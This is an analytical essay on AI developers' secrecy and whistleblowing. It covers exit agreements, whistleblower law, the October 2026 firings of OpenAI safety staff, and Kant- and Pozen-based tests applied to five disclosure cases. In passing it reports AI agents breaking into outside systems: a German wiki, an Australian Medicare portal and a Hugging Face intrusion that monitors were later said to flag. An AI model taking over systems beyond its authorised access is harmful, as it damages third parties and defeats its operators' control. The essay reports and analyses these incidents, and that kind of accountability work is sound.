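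*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the lawmakers' complaint that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August. OpenAI has since said that its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. That suggests the two employees had found a real gap.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. In the full letter, which VentureBeat printed, they also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are too narrow,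 because they focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks are not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline is much less useful when managers already know about a problem and have decided to accept it.

The signatories also asked companies not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Few companies would agree to that, since each employee would decide alone when the channels had failed and what was safe to publish.

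### What a company may ask employees not to say

An engineer who leaves an AI developer may know a training method that cost millions to find, an unfixed security flaw and the contents of customers' private chats. A nondisclosure agreement, which forbids her to reveal such information, is easy to justify, and few developers would give her access to any of it without one.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids an employee to criticise the company, even if she reveals nothing secret. It would stop her from saying, "I think the company rushes its safety tests," which a nondisclosure agreement would allow as long as she didn't describe the tests. Companies often pay for such a promise when someone leaves on bad terms, because they can't easily answer an angry former employee without discussing private personnel matters. That is a fair bargain at a furniture company, but at a company whose products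 could hurt people outside it, those people lose a warning without being compensated.

Some agreements also forbid the employee to mention that the agreement exists. Suppose ten people leave a developer and five of them think it is reckless. If agreements silence four of the five, outsiders hear one critic, and the other nine seem content. Outsiders would read less into that silence if they knew about the agreements. Keeping the agreements secret leaves them with a false belief about what former staff think, without protecting any technology.

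### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned as part of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, was free to discuss the agreement because he had refused to sign it, and he expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth as a result.

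Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have been in the documents and he had not known about it. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading closely. But the threat could still silence former employees, who had no way of knowing that OpenAI wouldn't carry it out.

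Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. It kept the duty of confidentiality, so former staff could now criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets, an arrangement the company could have defended from the start.

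In July anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Federal rules forbid impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures.

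Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. That month Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and that some agreements were unclear about whether people could disclose those terms. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

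### What protects employees now

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people, including contractors, immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets included in a court filing under seal. An employer that does not mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from an employee it later sues.

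The act does not stop the company from firing the person, and it does not protect someone who reports a danger that involves no violation of law. A person may also have to go through a lawsuit to establish that the immunity applies. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's claim against an employee who had given boxes of its documents to his lawyer, because the court could not yet tell whether he had met the conditions for immunity.

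California's SB 53 protects covered employees of frontier developers who tell certain people that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe this. The developer may not punish these disclosures or prohibit them by contract. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and inform officers and directors every quarter.

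The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to find a problem is not covered, and neither are contractors, such as those who used Anthropic's models without the biological weapons filters.

Anthropic promises more than the law requires in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promises not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, and any non-disparagement clause must let them disclose that it exists. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously to a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy and, if the complaint concerns that officer, a board member. The board gets quarterly updates,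 including on complaints that turned out to be unfounded.

The 200 or more employees who receive the unredacted risk reports are well placed to use these channels. If a company misled the public in a way that 200 of its own staff could recognise, some of them would probably protest. But they are not allowed to publish what they read. The reporting channel covers breaches of the policy, so it might not help someone who thinks the policy is too weak. If Anthropic confirms a serious breach, it must tell the board but only "may" tell the public. Anthropic can also amend all of these promises, as it amended its promise to pause.

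| Protection | Who can use it | Whom they can tell | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone, including contractors | Officials and lawyers in confidence, courts under seal | Suspected violations of law |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the most serious safety risks | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Catastrophic danger or violations of the act |
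| Anthropic's reporting channel | Its staff | Designated executives, sometimes a board member | Breaches of its safety policy |

Suppose an OpenAI employee had wanted to tell somebody that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki. The incident fell far short of a catastrophe, so SB 53 would probably not have protected her. If she suspected that the agents had broken a law, California's general whistleblower statute would have protected a report to the authorities or to her manager. Neither law would have protected her for telling the wiki's owner, who had the most use for the information.

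### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The news broke on October 1. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the company's statement that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI adds that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.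 An internal memo told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story to the press about OpenAI's Astra model and say they never knowingly went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They gave different accounts of what the company had told each of them:

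| Researcher | Reason OpenAI reportedly gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and shared no company intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

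Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and without details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct to *Fortune* but did not link the dismissals to METR.

According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood had investigated the Hugging Face break-in with METR. Disappearing messages are a common precaution against hackers, but a company investigating a leak would understandably find them suspicious. They may also have erased evidence that could have cleared the researchers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, mentions a *Bloomberg* report that some of the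 information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If the report is right, a company may fairly protect that kind of secret.

Both sides could be telling the truth. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and he may still have told it something he shouldn't have or used a channel the company had forbidden. OpenAI may have found real violations and enforced its rules more strictly because the three were inconvenient. An outsider would need the messages, the written rules in force when they were sent, and some idea of how OpenAI treats similar lapses by staff who don't work on safety to decide between these possibilities, and none of that is public. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the messages, but they don't explain why it would refuse to give Korbak details of his own conduct. It could also let an independent investigator read the file and publish a conclusion.

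The researchers may have little legal protection. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't be protected. Otherwise an employee could hand secrets to any organisation that called itself a safety group. But METR's researchers may understand a technical warning better than the attorney general's staff would. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by naming a few qualified reviewers who could lawfully receive disclosures and would have to keep them confidential.

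OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher, said the company gave him a warning for sending the board a memo about its weak security, and later told him it was firing him because of the memo. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* repeats his account and treats it as alarming if true. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his departure.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct last month is grounds for dismissal now, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". This is their most persuasive point, and it holds whether or not the company had good grounds. An employee who can't tell which message got a colleague fired has reason to avoid outside reviewers, who will then learn less. Nobody outside the company can measure how many conversations have stopped. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside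 organisations, and the company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the embedded assessors the company announced in November.

### How much a resignation should count

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same legislation. He disclosed no hidden test results. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he argued that the companies' safety work was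 inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI the next month is more relevant to what the company publishes. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he called the company's culture "broken". He wrote that OpenAI's practice of looking for problems after release and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI said it continues to strengthen its safety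 and security practices.

People who leave a company are not a representative sample of its staff. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common pattern in which a technology company builds a safety team, executives lose interest and cut its funding, and some of the idealists on it speak out. These people are more likely than their colleagues to notice a problem, and also to see one where others don't. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo suspected other safety researchers had left because they shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building human-level AI and was not ready for it. Several resignations may therefore reflect one shared forecast. The people who stay are not representative either, because the most worried have left and many of the rest own shares.

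A calculation with invented numbers shows why a single warning from a large company says little. Suppose each employee of a careful company has a 0.1% chance of resigning this year with a public warning, and each employee of a reckless one has a 0.2% chance. If *n* employees decide independently, and each has a chance *p*, the chance of at least one warning is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 5,000 employees, the chance of at least one warning is about 99.3% at the careful company and almost 100% at the reckless one. An outsider who thinks the two equally likely should barely change her mind when she learns that there has been at least one warning. Ten warnings would be about seven times as likely at the reckless company. But one resignation can prompt another, so ten friends who leave together are much weaker evidence than ten strangers who leave.

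In a team of ten people, the chance of a warning is about 1% at the careful company and 2% at the reckless one. A warning from that team should raise the outsider's belief that the company is reckless from 50% to about 67%. But she has to choose the team in advance, based on what its members know. Everyone who leaves belongs to some small team, so if she chose the team afterwards, every resignation would look significant.

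The team that writes safety reports is an obvious one to choose, which is a reason to give Robinson's warning more weight. Coxon helped build models, so he was well placed to see how fast they were improving but less well placed to judge safeguards. He gave up a career in the industry, so he was probably sincere, but his forecast could still be wrong.

Confidentiality limits what current and former employees can say publicly. Someone who has seen an alarming test result may be able to say only that she is worried. Someone who has seen nothing unusual may say the same, so outsiders may be unable to tell the two warnings apart. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former employee with specific evidence can take it to officials in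 confidence and say publicly that she has done so. If the company thinks her warning is baseless, it can release her from confidentiality on that subject. If it refuses, it should at least let a reviewer hear her.

Warnings from employees who stay avoid some of these problems. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as intended. His percentage is a personal forecast, and people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to choose his line of work. His remark about the missing plan deserves more weight, because in his role he would know if Anthropic had one.

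## Criteria for telling legitimate confidentiality from deceptive opacity

An engineer who signs a confidentiality agreement may keep quiet about both a clever training method and a failed safety test. Most people would accept her silence about the method and object to her silence about the test, but they can't see what she is hiding, so they need criteria they can apply without knowing the secret. Philosophers and lawyers have looked for such criteria since the eighteenth century, mostly with governments in mind, and much of what they found also applies to AI developers.

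### The publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the rule a person acts on. Because the test applies to the rule and not to each act, it allows some secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police planning a raid on the local mafia. They can't announce the date, but they could announce that they keep the dates of raids secret.

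Kant's examples depend on whether announcing a plan would defeat its purpose. A large state that plans to annex a small neighbour cannot say so, because other states would unite against it. But announcing the date of a raid would also defeat its purpose, even when there is nothing wrong with the raid. The philosopher David Luban suggested asking why publicity would get in the way, and counting this against a rule only if the people who would resist have morally good grounds. A developer can announce that it never publishes instructions for making nerve agents, and only would-be poisoners have cause to complain. It could not announce a rule of hiding any safety failure that would drive customers away, because its customers would justifiably leave.

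Passing the test does not make a rule fair. Kant meant it only to identify unjust rules, and a tyrant who is strong enough can openly announce that he will execute rebels. A developer whose customers had nowhere else to go could likewise announce that it publishes no safety results, and lose nothing. Kant had an ideal, rational public in mind, so a better test is whether reasonable people would accept the rule, which is a stricter standard than whether the company could get away with announcing it.

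The answer also depends on how precisely the rule is worded. Any company could announce "We keep secrets when we have good reason", but none could safely announce which of its servers has an unfixed flaw. Kant gave no guidance on the right level of detail. A workable approach is for a developer to state what kind of information it withholds, why, and who decides, and to leave out only the details that must stay secret for that reason. For example, "We withhold ways around our safeguards until we have fixed them" is specific enough for a reader to object to.

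Moral philosophers now associate the publicity requirement mainly with John Rawls. Brad Hooker, who defends it in *Publicity in morality* (2010), describes it as the idea that moral rules must be suitable for being "widely known and explicitly recognized", so that people can use them to justify their behaviour to others. A rule can meet this requirement without being published. But Luban thought officials were more likely to write policies that could withstand publicity if they expected those policies to become public, which is a reason for developers to publish their policies on secrecy.

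Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view. He thought that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A company might use the same reasoning to hide harmless test failures because the public would panic over them, and to hide its policy of doing so. It might even be right about a particular failure. But Sidgwick had in mind an "enlightened few" who could work out the consequences for everyone, and a company with a product to sell would struggle to convince anyone that it is one of them.

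### Approving a rule without seeing the secret

Nobody can ask the public to approve a secret without revealing it. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political scientist Dennis Thompson suggested a way around this problem that he called second-order publicity, in which people can debate and approve the rules for keeping secrets without seeing the secrets themselves.

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen describes a process in which the public first chooses a rule, officials apply it to facts the public can't see, and the public later examines how officials used it. California's SB 53 roughly follows this pattern. Legislators listed the permitted grounds for redaction, developers apply them, and investigators can check the redactions afterwards because developers must keep the unredacted text.

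A company's own secrecy policy lacks the first step, since nobody outside the company chose it. Publishing the policy early partly makes up for this, because a company that writes its policy only after it has something to hide can tailor the policy to the secret.

### Shallow and deep secrets

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction between shallow and deep secrets in 1988. If an employee learns that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said, that is a shallow secret, because she knows there is something she doesn't know. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, it is a deep secret. She can respond to a shallow secret by asking questions or looking for another job, but vigilance can't protect her from a deep one. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust.

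Pozen applied the idea to governments and replaced the sharp division with a scale. On his account, the depth of a secret depends on four things:

- how many people know that it exists
- what sorts of people they are
- how much they know
- when they find out

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the company's unredacted risk reports, but one outside reviewer may do more to make a secret shallower than another hundred colleagues. Timing also matters, because people need the information while they can still act on it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems learned of OpenAI's access only after handing over their work.

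To make a secret shallow rather than deep, an AI company has to say enough for a reader to ask a sensible question about it. A company could argue that none of its secrets are deep because everyone knows that AI companies have secrets. Pozen discusses a similar argument about the American government's radiation experiments on people during the Second World War. The public expected secret military research but had no notice of anything like those experiments. The sentence "We have left out some sensitive information" in a system card gives about as little notice that the model failed a safety test.

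Deep secrets are also riskier for the people who keep them. Staff who object to a shallow secret can argue about it with many people without giving it away, but those who object to a deep one may see no option except to expose it fully. Pozen's example is Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who exposed a secret surveillance programme by telephoning *The New York Times*. The OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki may also have felt they had no other option.

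Some of Pozen's argument applies only to governments, which act in their citizens' name and spend public money. But Scheppele developed the distinction from disputes between private parties. A stranger whom an AI model could harm is also at least as vulnerable as the employee with the secretive boss.

Even shallow secrets can conceal illegal conduct, as the legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon points out. A company could truthfully say that it is withholding an incident report that describes a crime. Shallow secrets also leave people guessing. CyberScoop reports that in the days before Anthropic and OpenAI explained themselves in December 2026, people online feared that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. That is a reason to say a little more about a shallow secret rather than make it a deep one, which would have left people with nothing to go on when the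 news leaked.

### The seven tests

These ideas, together with the record of the companies, suggest seven tests of whether a developer's secrecy is legitimate:

1. Existence. Does the company disclose that it is withholding something? If not, outsiders don't know to ask about it, look elsewhere or lower their confidence.
2. Reason. Could the company defend its reason in public? A reason that works only while nobody hears it probably serves the company at other people's expense.
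3. Accuracy. Would the company's public statements mislead someone, in the eyes of a reader who knew the hidden facts? Secrecy can justify saying less, but it can't justify creating a false belief.
4. Scope. Does the company withhold only what the reason requires? A good reason for removing one number does not cover the page around it.
5. Expiry. Has the company set an end date, or named an event that will make it reconsider? Rivals catch up and engineers fix flaws, so a good reason may not stay good.
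6. Review. Has someone independent seen the material and said whether it matters? Otherwise the company is the only judge of its own secret.
7. Even-handedness. Does the company treat good and bad news alike? If a rule about trade secrets somehow catches only embarrassing results, the stated reason is probably not the real one.

Adding up the number of passes would be a mistake, because a company could pass six tests and still deceive people.

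Accuracy is always required, because a company can meet that requirement by claiming less. But the people who know the hidden facts are the least able to read a statement as an outsider would, so a developer could show its draft to someone who doesn't know those facts, ask what she concludes, and compare her answer with the truth. Anthropic's August sentence that AI was "not yet" doubling the pace of its research would probably have failed this test.

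Legitimate confidentiality also requires a defensible reason, because without one there is nothing to weigh against the public's interest in knowing. The reason determines how much a company may withhold, but a company can exceed that limit by a little or a lot. If it has good grounds for three redactions and makes ten, it should restore the text removed by the other seven, and the three remain legitimate.

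Scope is also the criterion that companies can most easily make excuses for failing. Intelligence agencies argue that an enemy can combine individually harmless details into a revealing picture, an argument lawyers call the mosaic theory. This does happen, but, as Pozen objects, the argument could justify withholding any fact, since any fact might contribute to such a picture. A developer that relies on it should be able to tell a reviewer what the combined details would reveal and who could use that information.

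In nearly every case, a company must disclose that a secret exists. The exception, for secrets that would be dangerous even to acknowledge, has to be narrow, or every company would claim it.

The remaining tests provide evidence about a company but don't settle whether its secrecy is legitimate. A company can fairly keep some things secret for decades, such as a manufacturing method or a user's medical questions, so the lack of an end date doesn't prove bad faith. The lack of one is more worrying when the company is withholding something because it is dangerous, since other people will probably discover it eventually. A small developer may have an honest reason for secrecy but no money for a reviewer, and a reviewer may approve dishonest secrecy by mistake. A single decision rarely shows whether a company is even-handed, because even-handedness is a pattern across many decisions.

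A company that fails the accuracy criterion on something material is being deceptively opaque. One that fails only on reason or scope may have kept a secret it had no right to keep, but without deceiving anyone. The distinction is useful because people often accuse a company of lying when the better complaint is that it should have told them something.

### Five cases compared

| Test | Cryptography statement | Acceleration assessment | Medicare delay | Revision to version 3.0 | FrontierMath contract |
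|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes: the companies said what they were leaving out | Yes: METR described the gaps | No: Australia had no reason to ask | Partly: Anthropic announced the end of the pause, but not many smaller changes | No: most people knew of no sponsor |
| Reason | Yes: attackers could use the method | Yes: rivals could speed up | Partly: checking facts justifies days, not a month | No: both texts were public | Partly: weak once OpenAI advertised its score |
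| Accuracy | Mostly: "not an immediate threat" may reassure too much | Yes: METR explained how uncertain it was | Partly: OpenAI's public account left out the test file | Partly: readers of the announcement would miss some changes | No: people thought only Epoch had the problems |
| Scope | Partly: rough dates would probably have been safe | Unclear: outsiders can't judge each redaction | No: it kept out the people who could fix the flaw | No: a full list would have cost little | No: Epoch could have mentioned an unnamed sponsor |
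| Expiry | No: no date or trigger | Apparently not | None known | No: the changelog entry stayed general | No: it depended on OpenAI's permission |
| Review | Partly: only government agencies | Yes: METR said which redactions mattered | None known | Yes: anyone can compare the texts | No: Epoch was a party to the contract |
| Even-handedness | Yes: they confirmed bad news | Mostly: the alarming headline stayed in | Partly: OpenAI volunteered the news, but late | No: weakened promises went unlisted more often | No: OpenAI advertised the score but not its access |
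| Verdict | Legitimate, with gaps | Legitimate, but readers depend on METR | Unjustified delay | Open about the pause, opaque about details | Deceptive opacity |

The cryptography statement could reasonably be judged more harshly for accuracy. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA issued its own notice on December 2 calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The NSA and two other agencies issued a milder joint statement the same day, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The companies repeated only the milder wording, but they linked to the NSA's announcement, so a careful reader could learn that the agency was more worried.

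The plainer charge against OpenAI over the Medicare delay is that it failed to warn people whom its own agent had put at risk, which is serious in itself. One could also call the delay deceptive because Services Australia went on believing that nobody had broken into its portal, but OpenAI had given the agency no assurance about that.

The FrontierMath silence was worse on the accuracy test than Anthropic's incomplete changelog, partly because it was harder for outsiders to detect. Anyone could find the changelog's omissions in an afternoon by comparing versions 2.2 and 3.0, but a FrontierMath contributor could not have discovered by reading that OpenAI had the problems.

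None of the five cases clearly had an end date or a trigger for review. Adding one would have been the easiest improvement in most of them.

### Secrets whose existence is dangerous

Before December 2, the public did not know that anyone had found the cryptographic weaknesses. Other researchers would have learned from an earlier announcement that there was something to find, perhaps before defenders had any guidance. The companies had told the US government, so the secret was somewhere in the middle of Pozen's scale.

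Pozen accepts that even a vague announcement can sometimes do harm. In one of his examples, health officials discover an unknown virus and don't yet know how it spreads. An announcement might cause panic, but without one people wouldn't know to take precautions. The officials are experts on viruses, but they have no special skill in weighing panic against people's wish to protect themselves. An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model is in a similar position, with the added difficulty that it may want to sell the model.

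A developer that hides a secret's existence may say that the public would agree to the secrecy if it knew the facts. Pozen argues that people who hide secrets this way have little basis for that belief, because they could test it only by telling more people the secret.

American agencies partly solve this problem by sometimes refusing to confirm or deny that a document requested under freedom of information law exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. It protects the secret only if the agency gives the same answer when no such document exists. Otherwise, the refusal would reveal that the document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such replies as compatible with Kant's test, as long as people can publicly debate the grounds for them and someone checks how officials use them.

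A developer could adopt the same approach by announcing in advance a short list of subjects, such as attacks on widely used encryption, on which it will neither confirm nor deny a discovery. It would promise to report any such discovery to a named authority within days, and to the public by a deadline that only the authority could extend. It could also publish a rough count of these cases each year. American technology companies already report secret national security requests in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, which show the scale without revealing any single request.

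Few safety failures would qualify. If a company announces that its model failed a test for help with chemical weapons, criminals may learn which model to try, but the company can fix or withdraw the model first. After that, only the details of the failure are dangerous to disclose.

### When safety and business point the same way

Anthropic said it redacted METR's acceleration study to avoid helping other developers move faster. Chan and Huamani report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI companies to slow down. The stated reason fits that call, but it also fits the interest any company in a race has in slowing its rivals.

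A safety reason for secrecy can be true even if the secrecy also benefits the company commercially, just as an operation can be necessary even though the surgeon is paid for it. If the safety reason would justify the secrecy on its own, the company may profit from it. Otherwise, the company should give the commercial reason instead, and accept that people will give that reason less weight when the hidden facts concern a danger to them.

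Outsiders can't see a company's motives for secrecy directly, but they can see whom it keeps out and what it discloses when disclosure is profitable. A company that fears only misuse or copying should let in a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement and works for no competitor, since she could not copy a training method as a rival could. A company that fears embarrassment will want to keep her out too. If a company calls a chart too sensitive for a safety report and then shows it to customers, sensitivity was not its reason for leaving the chart out.

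A reviewer who sees all the redactions can also count them. Suppose a report contains ten sensitive results, five reassuring and five alarming, and the company redacts four. If it paid no attention to how the results made it look, the chance that all four would be alarming is:

(5 × 4 × 3 × 2) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) ≈ 2.4%

A reviewer who found this pattern should ask for an explanation. The reason may be innocent, since describing a broken safeguard helps attackers more than describing a working one. She would learn more by comparing results that are about equally dangerous to publish.

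She would also have to decide whom the news is bad for. Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic in September as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. The conclusion "Our models are improving twice as fast" alarms legislators but may please shareholders. Anthropic's decision to leave it in METR's study is therefore weaker evidence of candour than it first appears. It is still some evidence, because the company was also facing calls for stricter laws.

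Companies could make it easier to tell legitimate confidentiality from deceptive opacity by labelling each redaction with its reason. Readers would ask different questions about text "removed to protect the public" than about text "removed to protect our lead", and a reviewer could judge whether the labels were right.

### Reviewers nobody can name

A reviewer's name can be kept secret for good reasons. She may have seen how to break widely used encryption, which makes her a target for spies, or she may work for an intelligence agency that does not identify its staff. But without her name, readers can't check whether she is competent or owns shares in the company. She also has less to lose by being wrong, since a mistake won't damage her public reputation.

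Scientific journals have a similar problem, because authors usually don't know who reviewed their papers, but they know the editor, who chooses the reviewers and is accountable for the choice. An AI developer could likewise ask a named body, independent of the company, to pick the reviewers, check them for conflicts of interest and publish how many there were and whether any disagreed. Britain's cybersecurity agency did something like this in December, when its chief technology officer publicly vouched for the work of analysts he did not name.

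If the company chooses an anonymous reviewer itself, readers should give her approval little more weight than the company's own word.

### Honest secrecy that leaves people unable to judge

A company could pass all seven tests and still leave the public with almost no evidence. Suppose a risk report rests on ten findings, and the company redacts eight, each for a good reason that a reviewer accepts. The company has deceived nobody, but readers have only two findings to judge a danger that may affect them.

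The acceleration assessment came close to this. METR could describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. The problem is likely to grow, because as AI models do more of the research at these companies, more of the evidence about risk will also show how to build better models.

A company can pass these tests without having shown that its models are safe, because the tests measure only whether it is hiding something improperly. A drug company may have excellent reasons to keep its manufacturing process from competitors, but a regulator who could not see the trial results would not approve the drug. Evidence that nobody outside an AI developer has examined should likewise count for very little in the developer's favour, however good the reason for hiding it.

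Companies can often narrow the gap with rounded figures, delayed publication or more reviewers, but they decide how far to go. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic commits only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside review of its risk reports. When a risk is large and there is little public evidence about it, somebody with legal authority and full access has to decide whether the company may continue, because the public can't judge the risk and the company has too much at stake.

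### How much openness developers owe

Some people think developers owe the public everything they know about the risks of their models. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in 1861, when he opposed the secret ballot. He reasoned that a vote affects other people, so the voter should cast it "under the eye and criticism of the public". A company that trains a frontier model affects far more people than a voter does, and most of them never agreed to the risk.

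This view is right that people have a strong claim to know about dangers that others impose on them, but that claim doesn't extend to knowing how to cause the danger. Families who live below a dam should be told if an inspector finds a crack, but they gain nothing if she also publishes where to put the explosives. Mill himself accepted that secrecy could be the lesser evil where powerful people would use publicity to coerce voters.

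Complete openness can also reduce how much people write down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, officials who know citizens can request their documents may settle awkward matters in conversation instead of in writing. Engineers who expected strangers to read every message about a safety problem would probably do the same, leaving fewer records for a later investigator.

Defenders of full openness may argue that if a company can't tell people enough to judge a risk, it shouldn't impose the risk. For a risk of catastrophe, that seems right unless some public body has examined the evidence on people's behalf. But the argument concerns who may decide whether to take the risk, and publishing dangerous details would not help the public decide.

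At the other extreme, some argue that companies owe nothing beyond what the law requires. Governments exercise power over citizens and answer to them, while a private company answers to its owners and customers. Legal duties are the same for every competitor and known in advance. Moral demands for openness are vaguer and fall hardest on companies that care about their reputation. A developer that publishes its failures may lose business to one that doesn't.

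These are good reasons to prefer laws to voluntary disclosure, but they don't show that a company has only legal duties. OpenAI had a duty to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, although American AI law almost certainly did not require it. Someone who accidentally broke a neighbour's lock would likewise have a duty to warn the neighbour, even if no law required it.

Legislators also rely on the companies for much of what they know about AI. If developers told them only what existing law required, legislators would struggle to find out which new laws were needed. Developers also publish safety frameworks, test results and assurances to win trust, and a company that asks people to rely on its statements takes on a duty to make those statements reliable.

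A developer can pass all seven tests without being fully open. It may keep its training methods, its customers' data and its most dangerous discoveries secret if it admits to doing so, has a defensible reason, withholds no more than that reason requires and says nothing misleading. It must still warn people it has put in danger and give outsiders a fair idea of how much they don't know.
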